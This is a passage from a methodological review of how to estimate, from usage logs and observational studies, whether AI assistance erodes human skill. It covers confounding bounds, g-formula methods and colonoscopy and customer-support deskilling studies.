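Several methods put bounds directly on a CATE by assuming a limit on how much a hidden confounder can change the odds of treatment. *Bounds on the conditional and average treatment effect with unobserved confounding factors* (Yadlowsky, Namkoong and colleagues, 2018) develops one that works with any machine-learning model. *B-Learner* (2023) presents a meta-learner for the same purpose. The analyst chooses a number Λ (lambda) and assumes that knowing the hidden confounder would multiply or divide the odds of treatment by at most Λ. Setting Λ to 1 means assuming there is no hidden confounding.

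Suppose developers with certain recorded characteristics accept half of their suggestions. Half of the accepted cases score 90 for quality and half score 70, for an average of 80. Half of the rejected cases score 86 and half score 66, for an average of 76, so the estimated effect of accepting is +4.

With Λ = 2, the true chance of acceptance for each of these cases could be anywhere from one third to two thirds. An accepted case that had a one-third chance represents three similar cases, two of which the developer rejected, while one that had a two-thirds chance represents only 1.5. The average for accepted cases is furthest off if the least likely acceptances all had the highest scores or all had the lowest. If they had the highest, the top third of scores should count 1.5 times and the rest 0.75 times, which raises the average to 82.5. If they had the lowest, the average falls to 77.5.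 The same calculation for rejected cases gives a range of 73.5 to 78.5.

| Λ | True chance of acceptance | Average if accepted | Average if rejected | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 80 | 76 | +4 |
| 1.5 | 40% to 60% | 78.3 to 81.7 | 74.3 to 77.7 | +0.7 to +7.3 |
| 2 | 33% to 67% | 77.5 to 82.5 | 73.5 to 78.5 | −1 to +9 |

Accepting suggestions helps if Λ is 1.5, but if Λ is 2 the data cannot show whether it helps or harms. A larger log would not narrow the range of possible effects at either value. A Λ of 2 is not extreme, since Λ is about 2.7 in the earlier example where skill reversed both signs.

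Chernozhukov and colleagues object that a limit of this kind is stricter than necessary because it must hold for every case, whereas their own bound restricts only averages. A confounder that matters a great deal for a few unusual cases can make Λ very large while causing little bias on average.

The log does not determine the right value of Λ, but a small experiment can rule out values that are too low. *Hidden yet quantifiable* (2023) uses randomised trials to put a lower bound on the strength of confounding in observational data. If an experiment on the developers in the example found an effect of −0.5, with little sampling error, Λ would have to be above 1.5, since the bounds for 1.5 include only positive effects. A company could then use a Λ of at least 1.5 for similar groups outside the experiment.

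### Advertising logs and Facebook experiments

Researchers have checked observational estimates against experiments since 1986, when the economist Robert LaLonde did so for an American job-training programme. Observational methods then and later gave mixed results, partly because the comparison groups came from national surveys and contained few people like the trainees. Young and Dillon reanalysed these data with trimming, tuning and averaging. With controls from one survey, four methods estimated a gain in earnings of between about $1,100 and $2,400, close to the experiment's $1,761. With controls from another survey, three methods estimated a gain of about $1,000 and the fourth a loss of about $1,300, while the experiment found a gain of $1,775.

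The largest comparison using software logs comes from advertising. Gordon, Moakler and Zettelmeyer (2022), in *Close Enough?*, analysed 663 experiments that advertisers ran on Facebook between November 2019 and March 2020. In each experiment, Facebook randomly barred some users from seeing an advertisement. In the median experiment, about 77% of the users who could see the advertisement did. The researchers tried to recover the effect without using the barred users, by comparing people who saw the advertisement with people who could have seen it but did not. They could adjust for more than 5,000 recorded features.

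The table gives the median lift, the percentage by which an advertisement increased an action among the people who saw it. Double machine learning combines outcome and propensity models with cross-fitting, much as the DR-Learner does. The other method compares people with similar propensity scores.

| Action | Experiment | Double machine learning | Propensity score matching |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early steps, such as viewing a page | 29% | 83% | 173% |
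| Middle steps, such as filling a basket | 18% | 58% | 176% |
| Final steps, such as buying | 5% | 24% | 64% |

Adjustment with double machine learning gave an estimate closer to the experimental one than the raw comparison did in roughly four fifths of cases. But across 1,673 combinations of experiment and action, the adjusted estimate was statistically indistinguishable from the experimental one only about a quarter of the time.

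Gordon and colleagues attribute the error more to the data than to the models. Facebook held an auction each time it could show someone an advertisement, and the result depended on rival bids and on constantly updated predictions about the user. But most of the 5,000 features described the person before the campaign began, and Facebook did not keep the details of each auction in a form that could explain who saw which advertisement. Weaker modelling may account for some of the error, because Gordon and colleagues tuned their models on a random subset of the experiments and applied the same settings to all of them, whereas Young and Dillon advise tuning for each dataset. Still, Young and Dillon succeeded on the general outcome with only about a dozen kinds of recorded information, which suggests that having the right fields matters more than having many.

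The errors were smaller when few people would have taken the action without the advertisement, which leaves little selection to correct. They were also smaller when a larger share of users had not seen the advertisement, which gives more people to compare with. Gordon and colleagues found the estimates unreliable even under the best conditions.

### From a software feature to a suggestion

Accepting a suggestion resembles the Facebook case more than the Windows case. A Windows user decides once whether to use a feature, probably for reasons related to what kind of user they are, and device records capture some of those reasons. A developer judges each suggestion against what she was about to write, and the software selects which suggestions to show at each moment. Storing the software's predictions with each suggestion would help account for the software's selection, as auction records would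 have helped at Facebook, but would not capture the developer's judgement.

The treatment is also harder to define. A feature is either on or off for two weeks, whereas acceptances differ in the ways already described. The outcomes of one developer's successive decisions also overlap, unlike those of separate devices. Microsoft could switch the feature on for people who had not asked for it. A company can likewise insert a suggestion into a developer's code automatically, but that is a different treatment from having her read it and decide to accept it.

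A usage log is easier to work with in some ways. Developers accept code completions far more often than Windows users opted in to the feature, so propensity scores need not be so close to zero. Each developer also accepts some suggestions and rejects others, so researchers can make comparisons within one person, which the Windows data do not allow.

None of these benchmarks measures human skill. The Windows outcomes are measures of device performance, and the Facebook outcomes are page views, purchases and similar actions. The job-training programme comes closest because it was meant to change what people could do, but the outcome was their earnings. Even if a log-based estimate of the effect of accepting suggestions matched an experiment perfectly, the comparison would cover only performance with AI assistance and would not test whether accepting suggestions erodes people's skill.

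## Deskilling as an effect of repeated use

Deskilling builds up over months of use, but the methods so far estimate the effect of a single choice. A developer's performance today may depend both on whether she has an assistant today and on how much she has used one before. *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making over Repeated Algorithm Exposure* (Wang and Baiocchi, 2026) defines four effects to separate these two influences.

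### Four effects of assistance

Let Y(past, now) be the average quality score of people's work on one date, where "past" and "now" are each 1 with assistance and 0 without it. For example, Y(1, 0) is the average score if people had the assistant for every earlier task but not for the current one. The scores below are invented.

| Earlier tasks | Current task | Symbol | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
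| Unassisted | Unassisted | Y(0, 0) | 70 |
| Unassisted | Assisted for the first time | Y(0, 1) | 78 |
| Assisted | Assisted | Y(1, 1) | 80 |
| Assisted | Unassisted | Y(1, 0) | 64 |

Each effect is a difference between two of these scores. The subscript t marks the date, and τₜ is not the CATE.

| Effect | Comparison | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Global, τₜ | Y(1, 1) − Y(0, 0): always assisted against never assisted | +10 |
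| Immediate, δₜ | Y(0, 1) − Y(0, 0): assisted for the first time against never assisted | +8 |
| Habituation, Δₜ | Y(1, 1) − Y(0, 1): long used to assistance against new to it | +2 |
| Skilling, λₜ | Y(1, 0) − Y(0, 0): assistance removed after long use against never assisted | −6 |

If nothing else changes, a log of assisted work shows scores rising from 78 to 80. Meanwhile, people have become 6 points worse at working alone than they would have been without the assistant.

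The immediate and habituation effects add up to the global effect, but the skilling effect is not part of that sum. If the first two are +8 and +2, the skilling effect could equally be −6, 0 or +6. Wang and Baiocchi show that the signs of the other effects indicate something about how people use the tool. For example, if assistance harms people's work at first and the harm then shrinks, they are probably learning to use the tool. But no combination of those signs shows what has happened to their skill.

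Taking the assistant away from people who are used to it does not show whether repeated use has changed their skill either. Their score falls from 80 to 64, and this 16-point drop equals the global effect minus the skilling effect. A tool that adds 16 points and leaves skill unchanged would produce the same drop, because people would have scored 64 without it all along. Measuring the change in skill requires a comparison with people who have never had the assistant.

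Wang and Baiocchi assume that the algorithm stays the same and that people do not influence one another. AI assistants change often, so a rise from 78 to 80 in a real log may just reflect a better model. Wang and Baiocchi also define the treatment as being shown the algorithm's output rather than accepting it. An analyst of a usage log has to choose a treatment that covers a longer period, such as using the assistant for most tasks in a given half-year.

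### Why the X-Learner does not estimate the skilling effect

A diagram of this effect has four boxes in a row: use of the assistant in the first half of the year, skill at midyear, use in the second half, and quality of work in the second half. An arrow runs from early use to skill, because using the assistant changes how people practice. Arrows run from skill to both later use and quality, because skilled people are more willing to work without the assistant and their work is better. Another arrow runs from later use to quality. The last runs directly from early use to quality and covers any effect the skill test misses, such as people losing the habit of starting a task alone.

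An analyst therefore should not ignore skill, because it confounds the effect of later use, but should not hold it constant either, because it carries part of the effect of early use. Medical researchers have the same problem with the HIV drug zidovudine. According to *Methodological Tutorial Series for Epidemiological Studies*, a patient's count of CD4 immune cells predicts both who gets the drug and who survives, and earlier doses change the count.

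Suppose a company chooses 1,000 of its 2,000 developers by lottery and gives them the assistant for six months. Everyone then takes a short test without AI. For the next six months, some developers in each group work with the assistant and some work without it.

| Assistant in first half | Skill at midyear | People | Work unaided in second half | Average unaided score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | High | 300 | 180 (60%) | 78 |
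| Yes | Low | 700 | 70 (10%) | 58 |
| No | High | 500 | 300 (60%) | 80 |
| No | Low | 500 | 300 (60%) | 60 |

We assume that the people who work unaided are typical of their row. If everyone had worked unaided in the second half, the lottery winners would have averaged 0.3 × 78 + 0.7 × 58 = 64 and the others 0.5 × 80 + 0.5 × 60 = 70. The skilling effect is 64 − 70 = −6, as before.

If an analyst compares only the people who worked unaided, the 250 early users average 72.4 and the 600 others average 70, so early use appears to raise unassisted performance by 2.4 points. The sign is wrong because most of the early users with low skill kept the assistant and so have no unaided scores. If the analyst compares people with equal midyear skill, early users score 2 points lower at both skill levels. This comparison leaves out the 4 points that people lost because early use made fewer of them skilled.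 An X-Learner trained on the unaided work, with early use as the treatment, would return +2.4 without the skill test and −2 with it.

*Causal inference and effect estimation using observational data* adds that controlling for such a variable can also cause collider bias, as it did with later editing in the earlier example. If an unrecorded trait such as determination improves both the test result and later work, controlling for the test result could make early use look less harmful than it was.

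*Model-agnostic meta-learners for estimating heterogeneous treatment effects over time* (Frauen, Hess and Feuerriegel, 2024) lists the X-Learner among several single-treatment methods that are "inherently biased" for effects over time. The X-Learner fails when later AI use depends on skill that earlier use has changed. It would still work if the company treated the lottery as one decision and tested everybody without AI at midyear. The company could then estimate which developers' test scores the first half-year of access had lowered.

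### The g-formula and weighting

The g-formula corrects the estimate by averaging over the skill levels that each history of use would produce. With a₁ for early use and a₂ for later use,

E[Y(a₁, a₂)] = Σ P(skill | a₁) × E[Y | a₁, skill, a₂],

where Σ adds up the terms for each skill level. For former users the shares are 30% high and 70% low, and for the others 50% and 50%, which gives 64 and 70. Ordinary adjustment uses the same mix for both groups, here 40% high and 60% low, so it gives 66 and 68.

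Another method, inverse probability weighting, weights each person by 1 divided by the probability of their history of use. A former user with low skill had a 0.5 chance of winning the lottery and then a 0.1 chance of working unaided, so each of the 70 who worked unaided counts 20 times. Everyone else who worked unaided counts 3.33 times. The weighted averages are again 64 and 70.

*Understanding Marginal Structural Models for Time-Varying Exposures* (Shinozaki and Suzuki, 2020) works through a similar case with 15,000 hypothetical people whose potential outcomes are all known. Treatment in the first period only, compared with no treatment, lowers the share with the outcome by 14 percentage points. Ignoring the intermediate variable gives an increase of 11 points, and ordinary adjustment gives a decrease of 4. The g-formula and weighting both give the correct 14-point decrease.

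Weighting relies on an accurate model of who gets treated. Shinozaki and Suzuki also tried a model in which the middle variable had the same influence on later treatment regardless of earlier treatment, which was false in their data. The estimated decrease became 12 or 7 points, depending on the equation they fitted with the weights. The same assumption would be wrong for the developers above, since skill affects later use only among those who had the assistant before.

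Two periods allow four histories of use, but twelve months allow 4,096, too many to estimate separately. A marginal structural model is an equation that relates the average potential outcome to the history of use, so that the analyst has fewer numbers to estimate. An example is

E[Y(a₁, a₂)] = β₀ + β₁a₁ + β₂a₂.

This version would be a poor choice for estimating deskilling because it assumes that earlier use has the same effect, β₁, whether or not the assistant is available now. This makes the skilling effect equal to the habituation effect. Fitted to the scores of 70, 78, 80 and 64 with equal weights, it estimates both at −2, although the skilling effect is −6 and the habituation effect is +2.

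A still simpler model counts the periods of use and assumes that each has the same effect. Shinozaki and Suzuki say that this kind of model may be the most common in practice. Fitted to the same four scores, it estimates a gain of 5 points for each period of AI use. The correct equation is 70 − 6a₁ + 8a₂ + 8a₁a₂, whose last term lets the effect of past use depend on present use. Doubly robust estimation does not correct a wrong marginal structural model.

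### Meta-learners over time

An organisation may also want to know whose skill suffers most. Frauen and colleagues adapt several meta-learners to estimate how the effect of one sequence of treatments relative to another varies with a person's recorded history. One applies the g-formula through repeated predictions, working backwards from the last period. Another extends the DR-Learner, and a third stabilises it by giving less weight to people whose histories were very unlikely.

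They tested these learners and a naive method on simulated data. The naive method treats the whole sequence as one treatment and adjusts only for what was known at the start. With two treatments in a row, its error was about eight times that of the stabilised learner. With three, the plain DR-Learner's error was also large, about six times the stabilised learner's, probably because it divides by a product of several small probabilities.

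Those products shrink quickly as the sequence gets longer. *Overlap-weighted orthogonal meta-learner for treatment effect estimation over time* (Hess, Frauen et al., 2025) points out that the chance of seeing a particular sequence falls exponentially with its length. At Microsoft, 32.5% of engineer-weeks had no recorded Copilot use. If those weeks were independent of one another, only about 1.4 engineers in a million would go twelve weeks without using it. Habits make long gaps more common than that, but the engineers with long gaps are then likely to differ from everyone else.

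Hess and colleagues respond by giving the most weight to people who had a reasonable chance of following either sequence. This makes the estimates less variable but changes which people they describe. A developer who would never work without the assistant has almost no influence on the result, though a company may worry most about her skills.

All these remedies need three things from the data.

- Skill, measured without AI in every period. A noisy measure leaves some of the confounding in place, as job titles did in the earlier example.
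- People at every level of use, for each combination of skill and past use that occurs.
- A record, in each period, of anything else that affects both later use and later results, such as deadlines.

The second requirement may become harder to meet the longer people use AI. Krakauer (2026), in *Competitive and Complementary Tools*, models competence and reliance as a feedback loop. If c is competence, x the share of steps a person hands to the tool and c_max the most competence they could build with it, then

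change in c = r(1 − x)(c_max − c) − μxc,

where r is the speed of learning and μ the speed of decay. For a fixed x, and with r equal to μ, competence settles at (1 − x) × c_max, so someone who hands over 30% of the steps keeps 70% of the possible competence. But x is not fixed in the model. It rises when competence falls below a threshold, and competence then falls further. Two people with the same access can therefore end up in opposite states, one skilled and seldom using the tool, the other unskilled and always using it.

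If that is right, a log would eventually contain few records of unskilled people working alone. Krakauer rates the evidence for the individual parts of the loop as mostly strong, but the evidence for two stable states as only indirect.

### The missing unassisted outcome

In the two-period example, the company observes unaided work after half a year of AI use in only 250 people. If those people had kept the assistant too, no method could estimate the skilling effect. The g-formula would have no average to use for former users, and weighting would divide by zero. Former users' unaided average could be anywhere on the 0 to 100 scale, so the skilling effect could be anything from −70 to +30, and a larger log would not narrow that range.

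A log of suggestions doesn't record unaided work, and the company's other systems record it only when people chose or were forced to work without the assistant. Those who chose to are often the most skilled, as in the example. An outage or an expired licence forces everyone to work without the assistant regardless of skill, so the comparison is fairer. But people can put off difficult work until the assistant returns, and a two-hour outage shows only how they perform in their first two hours without it.

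Measuring the skilling effect also requires estimating how the same people would work now if they had never used AI, and the data for that estimate can be missing too. In a company where everyone has had an assistant for two years, the nearest substitute is each person's record from before. That record does not show how much they would have learned from two more years of working without AI.

Assisted scores are a poor substitute for the missing unassisted scores. *Human-AI Conversational Behaviors Predict Unassisted Task Performance* (2026) reports a game experiment in which, among 97 participants, those who did better with AI tended to do worse without it (a correlation of −0.31). A company therefore could not identify its most able people from their assisted scores. The correlation does not show that AI made players worse, since weaker players may have followed its advice more closely.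 Asking people to rate their own performance would not help much either. After the unassisted rounds, players who had been given AI earlier rated their success higher than players who had never had it, although their results were not reliably better.

Wu, Belem and Fu (2026), in *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development*, found a similar problem when people solved logic puzzles before, during and after a period when AI was available. For participants who had asked the AI for help, predictions based on their assisted performance overestimated how well they later did alone.

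Some methods estimate long-term effects when long-term outcomes are scarce. *Orthogonal Learner for Estimating Heterogeneous Long-Term Treatment Effects* (Ma, 2026) combines a short-term dataset with a long-term one and uses early outcomes as surrogates for later ones. Such methods usually assume that the treatment affects the long-term outcome only through the surrogates. Assisted quality would fail as a surrogate in the example with four scores, where it rises by 2 points while unassisted quality ends up 6 points lower. A short unaided test a month after adoption would be a more plausible surrogate, but the company would have to run it.

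### Lost skill, lower effort and skill never formed

Even a correct estimate of −6 does not explain why people do worse alone. They may have lost an ability, be trying less hard, be out of practice at starting without help, or never have learned something they would otherwise have learned.

*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) measured effort separately by giving people a skip button. Participants worked through fraction problems with or without an AI assistant, and those who had it lost it without warning for the last three problems. Wrong answers carried no penalty and pay did not depend on correct answers, so skipping a problem meant choosing not to try.

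In the better controlled of the two fraction experiments, people who had previously had access to the AI solved 71% of the last three problems, and the others solved 77%. The AI group skipped 10% of these problems and the others skipped 7%, a difference that was not statistically significant. Among attempted problems, the success rates were about 79% and 83%, so skipping may explain around a third of the gap. Lower effort could explain more, because people can also try less hard without skipping.

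Participants who said they had mainly asked the AI for answers scored 11 percentage points lower than on their own earlier test, while the control group's scores hardly changed. Lower effort, or missing the practice that the control group got during the session, is a likelier explanation than lost ability, because the whole session took about 15 minutes and adults do not forget how to handle fractions in that time. These participants also chose how to use the AI, so the drop may not be an effect of using it that way.

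Liu and colleagues tested people immediately after removing the AI and say they do not know whether the effect lasts for hours or days. *When AI performs, what remains?* (2026), a review of research on AI and human capability, notes that a drop measured straight after withdrawal may reflect motivation or adjustment to new conditions. *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026) also says that such results do not by themselves establish a lasting loss of skill. Paying people for correct answers and testing them again a week later would help distinguish these explanations. If payment closed the gap, reduced effort would account for most of it.

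People may perform worse just after taking over from automation, even if their effort and ability have not changed. In *Predicting Return-to-Manual Performance in Lower- and Higher-Degree Automation* (Griffiths, Bowden and colleagues, 2025), people did a simulated air traffic control task with software that helped detect conflicts between aircraft. When the software missed a conflict, people who had been using the more extensive automation took longer to resolve it. They may have known how to resolve it but been paying less attention. Developers might have a similar difficulty with their first unaided task and much less with their tenth, so a company should record several unaided tasks in a row. Even a quick recovery would not rule out lost skill, because people often relearn a skill faster than they first learned it.

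Distinguishing lost skill from skill that never formed requires a score from before the person started using AI. The three invented developers below all have a skilling effect of −6.

| Developer | Unaided score a year ago | Unaided score now | Score now if never assisted | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Senior | 70 | 64 | 70 | Lost 6 points |
| Mid-level | 66 | 64 | 70 | Lost 2 points and missed 4 points of growth |
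| Junior | 58 | 64 | 70 | Gained 6 points instead of 12 |

*Rethinking AI in clinical decision support* uses "deskilling" only for the decline of a skill someone already has. It uses "never-skilling" when AI takes over the work through which someone would have developed the skill, and "mis-skilling" when people learn errors from faulty AI output. A negative skilling effect can include any of the three.

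Skill loss over a year is plausible if people stop practising altogether. Krakauer cites a meta-analysis of 53 studies of unused skills, in which performance was about 1.4 standard deviations lower after a year without use, and cognitive skills decayed faster than physical ones. Developers with an assistant still practise some of their skills, so their skills should decay more slowly. Wu and colleagues describe their logic-puzzle results as weaker skill development, not skill loss. Participants who did more of the reasoning themselves while the AI was available gained more ability, but this is only an association because they were not randomly assigned to do more of the reasoning.

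A before-and-after comparison, like the one in the colonoscopy study discussed below, can detect the senior developer's loss. It would miss an effect of the same size in the junior developer, because it would show the junior developer improving. Someone who has worked with an assistant since their first day has no earlier score to compare with, so the only evidence would come from similar people who learned the job without an assistant.

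## What observational studies of deskilling have found

Few workplaces record how well people do without AI once they are used to having it. Hospitals that perform colonoscopies are an exception because they routinely count what their doctors find, and some keep counting when the AI is off. Researchers have also used records from customer support, an online mathematics platform and a programming-contest site. None of these studies randomly assigned people to work with or without AI for months. Researchers therefore have to estimate how the same people would have worked if they had never used AI, and most of the disagreement about the results is about how to estimate this.

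### A fall in detection at four Polish centres

In a colonoscopy, a doctor called an endoscopist looks for adenomas, growths in the bowel that can turn into cancer. The adenoma detection rate is the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma or cancer. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied four Polish centres that introduced AI software in late 2021 to mark suspected growths on the screen. It compared the detection rate in unassisted examinations from roughly three months before the software was introduced with the rate in unassisted examinations from the three months after. All 19 endoscopists had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies, and they averaged nearly 28 years of experience.

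| | Examinations | Adenoma detection rate |
|---|---|---|
| Before AI arrived | 795 | 28.4% |
| Afterwards, AI off | 648 | 22.4% |
| Afterwards, AI on | 734 | 25.3% |

The unassisted adenoma detection rate fell by 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). After adjustment for patients' age, sex and alarm symptoms, the odds of finding an adenoma were 31% lower than before.

The endoscopists' centres were taking part in a randomised trial of AI in cancer screening, for which the AI software switched on or off automatically by date. Patients who came for diagnosis got that day's setting, so the endoscopists did not choose which patients to examine without AI. This avoids a problem with most usage logs, where the people who work unaided may be the most skilled. Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, objects that the paper does not make clear whether randomisation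 determined the setting for every patient in the later unassisted group.

Even if it did, the dates determined only whether the AI was on or off after it was introduced. The 6-point fall is the difference between autumn and winter. Treating it as an effect of AI on skill means assuming that the same endoscopists would have kept finding adenomas at the earlier rate if they had never used AI, apart from differences that the adjustment covers.

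The last row of the table is a reason to doubt this. Budzyń and colleagues cite a meta-analysis of 20 randomised trials in which AI raised the detection rate by 8.1 points. If the winter patients had been like the autumn ones, and the doctors' skills had not changed, the rate with AI on should have been well above 28.4%, but it was 25.3%. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that doctors in the control groups of earlier trials may also have lost skill through using AI, which would mean those trials exaggerated its benefit. Zhou finds this explanation hard to support without checking whether those doctors had used AI before.

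Another possibility is that the winter patients had fewer adenomas to find. In the notation of the previous section, the table gives Y(1, 0) and Y(1, 1) for the winter, but Y(0, 0) only for the autumn. If doctors who had never used AI would have found adenomas in 24% of the winter patients, the skilling effect is 22.4 − 24 = −1.6 points, and always having AI raises detection by 1.3 points. If they would have found adenomas in 28.4%, the skilling effect is −6.0 points, and always having AI lowers detection by 3.1 points.

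### What else changed that winter

Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022, a few weeks after the centres introduced AI. The centres used the spare capacity to see more diagnostic patients from their waiting lists, and the number of examinations in the study rose from 795 to 1,382. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to observational study looking at detection rate of precancerous growths* (2025), Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, suggests that a busier schedule could have left doctors tired or short of time. This increase probably overstates the extra work, because the study counted only diagnostic examinations and the screening ones had stopped. The change in patients may matter more, since people who had been waiting for a less urgent examination could easily have had fewer adenomas than those who got an appointment in the autumn.

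Some of the recorded differences between the two groups would be expected to raise detection, and others to lower it. The share of men rose from 38% to 45%, and men have more adenomas, so Budzyń and colleagues argue that detection should have gone up. But the median age fell from 62 to 59, and patients aged 60 or over had 3.6 times the odds of having an adenoma found. Adjusting for these characteristics hardly changed the estimate. The adjustment is weaker for the reason for the examination, which is unknown for 37% of patients. In a Norwegian study described below, doctors found polyps of at least 5 millimetres in 56% of patients under surveillance for earlier polyps or cancer and in 30% of those with symptoms. The Polish regression separated only patients with alarm symptoms from everyone else. Budzyń and colleagues also compared detection within five groups of patients, divided by reason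 for examination, with unknown reasons as one group. Detection fell in all five, but none of the falls was statistically significant. Zhou thinks some confounding probably remains.

Chance may also have exaggerated the differences between centres.

| Centre | Detection rate before AI | Unassisted rate afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 39.7% | 27.6% |
| 1 | 29.4% | 21.0% |
| 4 | 22.9% | 19.0% |
| 2 | 21.7% | 20.9% |

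Budzyń and colleagues note that the large falls at centres 1 and 3 could be regression to the mean, the tendency of an extreme result to be followed by a more ordinary one. But regression to the mean alone should have raised the rates at the two lowest centres, and they fell slightly. The overall fall was also concentrated among the five female endoscopists, whose rate dropped from 37.5% to 22.4%. The rate among the 14 men dropped from 25.2% to 22.4%, which could be chance.

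If AI did cause the fall, the doctors may have become less attentive rather than less skilled. Osmani doubts that someone with 27 years of experience could lose a skill in three months, and suggests that the doctors may have changed their habits. Budzyń and colleagues cite an experiment in which doctors' eyes moved less during colonoscopy when AI was on, but they have no data on how long each doctor spent inspecting the bowel, which Zhou considers an important gap. Doctors in the Polish study found about as many advanced adenomas per examination as before (0.063 against 0.062), so the loss was among less advanced growths. Doctors who are used to the software pointing out small growths might miss more of them without it.

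In a letter with the same title as the study, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) describe the change as "skill reallocation", in which doctors practise a task less once a tool does it reliably and turn their attention to other tasks, such as exposing the whole bowel wall. They argue that this becomes unsafe only if hospitals let the unaided skill disappear. Replying to this and other letters, three of the researchers who ran the study call their work hypothesis-generating and say trials are needed to establish whether the effect is real.

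Other Polish centres without AI lost their screening patients in the same month, so their detection rates would show how much of the fall was unrelated to AI.

### Two colonoscopy studies that found no deskilling

Okumura and colleagues followed 53 endoscopists at one Japanese centre for three years. Half of the examination rooms had AI, and the researchers used propensity scores to match patients examined with and without it, leaving 4,712 examinations. According to the *Author commentary on Taishi Okumura et al* (2026), doctors whose earlier detection rate was at least 25% kept improving in unassisted examinations, while those with lower earlier rates showed no significant change.

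*Long-term learning and not deskilling* (2025), an editorial on the study, calls this the first robust evidence that long-term use does not deskill endoscopists. But the study had no comparison group of doctors who never used AI. Endoscopists get better with practice, so they might have improved more over the three years without the software. The result does rule out a large absolute decline, provided that patients in the unassisted rooms did not become easier to diagnose over time. The editorial also contrasts the study with the Polish one, saying that the decline there was greatest among less experienced doctors, although everyone in the Polish study was highly experienced. It notes that Okumura's team included developers of the AI system.

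The matching may not have made the two groups of patients alike. Henry and East (2026), in *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy*, noticed that doctors found invasive cancer in 1.8% of patients examined without AI and 0.7% of those examined with it. They suggest that AI distracts doctors with trivial growths. Okumura's *Reply to Henry and East* (2026) instead attributes the gap to unmeasured differences between the patients. It argues that the numbers were small (31 cancers against 16) and that the cancers averaged 2 centimetres across, so doctors hardly needed AI to see them. That is plausible, but such differences could also affect the trend in unassisted detection on which the finding of no deskilling depends.

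*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) reports a non-randomised prospective trial at three Norwegian clinics. All 13 endoscopists went through the same three phases in the same order. Each aimed to do at least 100 examinations before using AI, then 100 with it, and then 100 after the researchers had taken it away. The outcome, measured over 5,013 examinations, was the share in which the doctor found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres. Doctors were classed as inexperienced if they had done between 100 and 1,000 colonoscopies before the trial.

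| Endoscopists | Before AI | With AI | After AI | Odds ratio, after against before |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% | 1.03 (0.79 to 1.34) |
| 6 experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% | 0.93 (0.76 to 1.12) |

AI helped the inexperienced doctors while they were using it. After AI was removed, neither group differed significantly from its starting point. For the inexperienced doctors, the odds ratio, which adjusts for differences between endoscopists, shows almost no change. Their unadjusted rate may appear to have stayed up because three of the seven, all with below-average starting rates, did only 14 to 25 examinations in the last phase. The later figure therefore comes mostly from doctors who had always found more polyps.

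Using doctors as their own controls assumes that their detection rates would have stayed level without AI. This is reasonable for the experienced doctors, but an average of 17 months had passed for the inexperienced ones by the last phase, and we would expect them to improve in that time. A flat result for them could therefore hide a negative skilling effect, as with the invented junior developer who gained 6 points instead of 12. However, Pedersen and colleagues found no significant relationship between detection and the time a doctor had spent in the trial.

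The odds ratios in the table are also not adjusted for changes in the patients, because the analysts adjusted for patient characteristics only where a simpler model suggested that the phase mattered. In the last phase, the inexperienced doctors' patients were older, with a median age of 61 instead of 56, and fewer had inflammatory bowel disease. Doctors seldom find polyps in patients with that disease, so both changes should have raised detection, and adjustment would probably lower the inexperienced doctors' odds ratio of 1.03. The experienced doctors saw fewer surveillance patients than before, which should have lowered their detection rate, so adjustment might bring their odds ratio of 0.93 closer to 1.

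A true fall of 2 to 5 percentage points among experienced doctors would fit both the Norwegian and Polish results. The Norwegian confidence interval includes falls of up to about 5 points, and the Polish interval starts at a fall of 1.6. The Norwegian outcome also leaves out polyps smaller than 5 millimetres, and the Polish decline may have been in detecting those. AI made no detectable difference to the experienced Norwegian doctors even when it was on, so they may never have relied on it much.

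*The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) found that endoscopists trained with AI had better quality measures in their later independent work than those trained without it. The study included only six people, so differences in talent or teaching could explain the result.

### Customer support during AI outages

An older study by Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond suggests that customer support agents learned from using an AI assistant. The researchers used the assistant's outages to see how agents worked without it. According to Yao's summary in *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026), agents who had used the assistant still handled chats faster during outages than they had before they got it.

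Outages suit this kind of work fairly well, because with customers waiting, agents have less opportunity than developers to leave difficult cases until the software returns. But being faster than before does not establish that the assistant taught them anything, because agents also get faster through ordinary practice. A difference-in-differences comparison deals with this by subtracting the change over the same period among people who did not have the assistant:

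effect = (change among users) − (change among non-users)

Suppose that agents took these average times per chat. The numbers are invented.

| | Before AI | Months later, without AI | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents who had used AI | 40 minutes | 34 minutes | −6 |
| Agents who had never had it | 40 minutes | 37 minutes | −3 |

The skilling effect is −6 − (−3) = −3 minutes, so using the assistant made agents faster at working alone. If the agents without AI had reached 32 minutes instead, their change would have been −8 minutes and the effect +2 minutes. The AI users would then have improved by 2 minutes less than they would have without the assistant, even though they were still faster during an outage than before they got it.

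The method assumes parallel trends, meaning that without AI both groups would have changed by the same amount, even if they started at different levels. This assumption fails if, for example, a company gives the assistant first to the teams that are already improving fastest. Analysts usually check whether the groups followed similar trends before AI was introduced. Similar earlier trends are reassuring, but they can't prove that the trends would have stayed similar without AI.

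The same subtraction would help interpret the Polish colonoscopy results. If detection at centres without AI had fallen by 4 points that winter, only 2 points of the 6-point fall could be attributed to AI.

### Mathematics problems that a chatbot can answer

*Faster Completion, Less Learning* (Rismanchian, Uzun and colleagues, 2026) compares two kinds of mathematics problem. Nearly all older students could use ChatGPT when it came out in November 2022, so there was no obvious comparison group without AI. The data come from ALEKS, an online platform that adapts its questions to each student. Four of the five authors work for McGraw Hill, which owns ALEKS.

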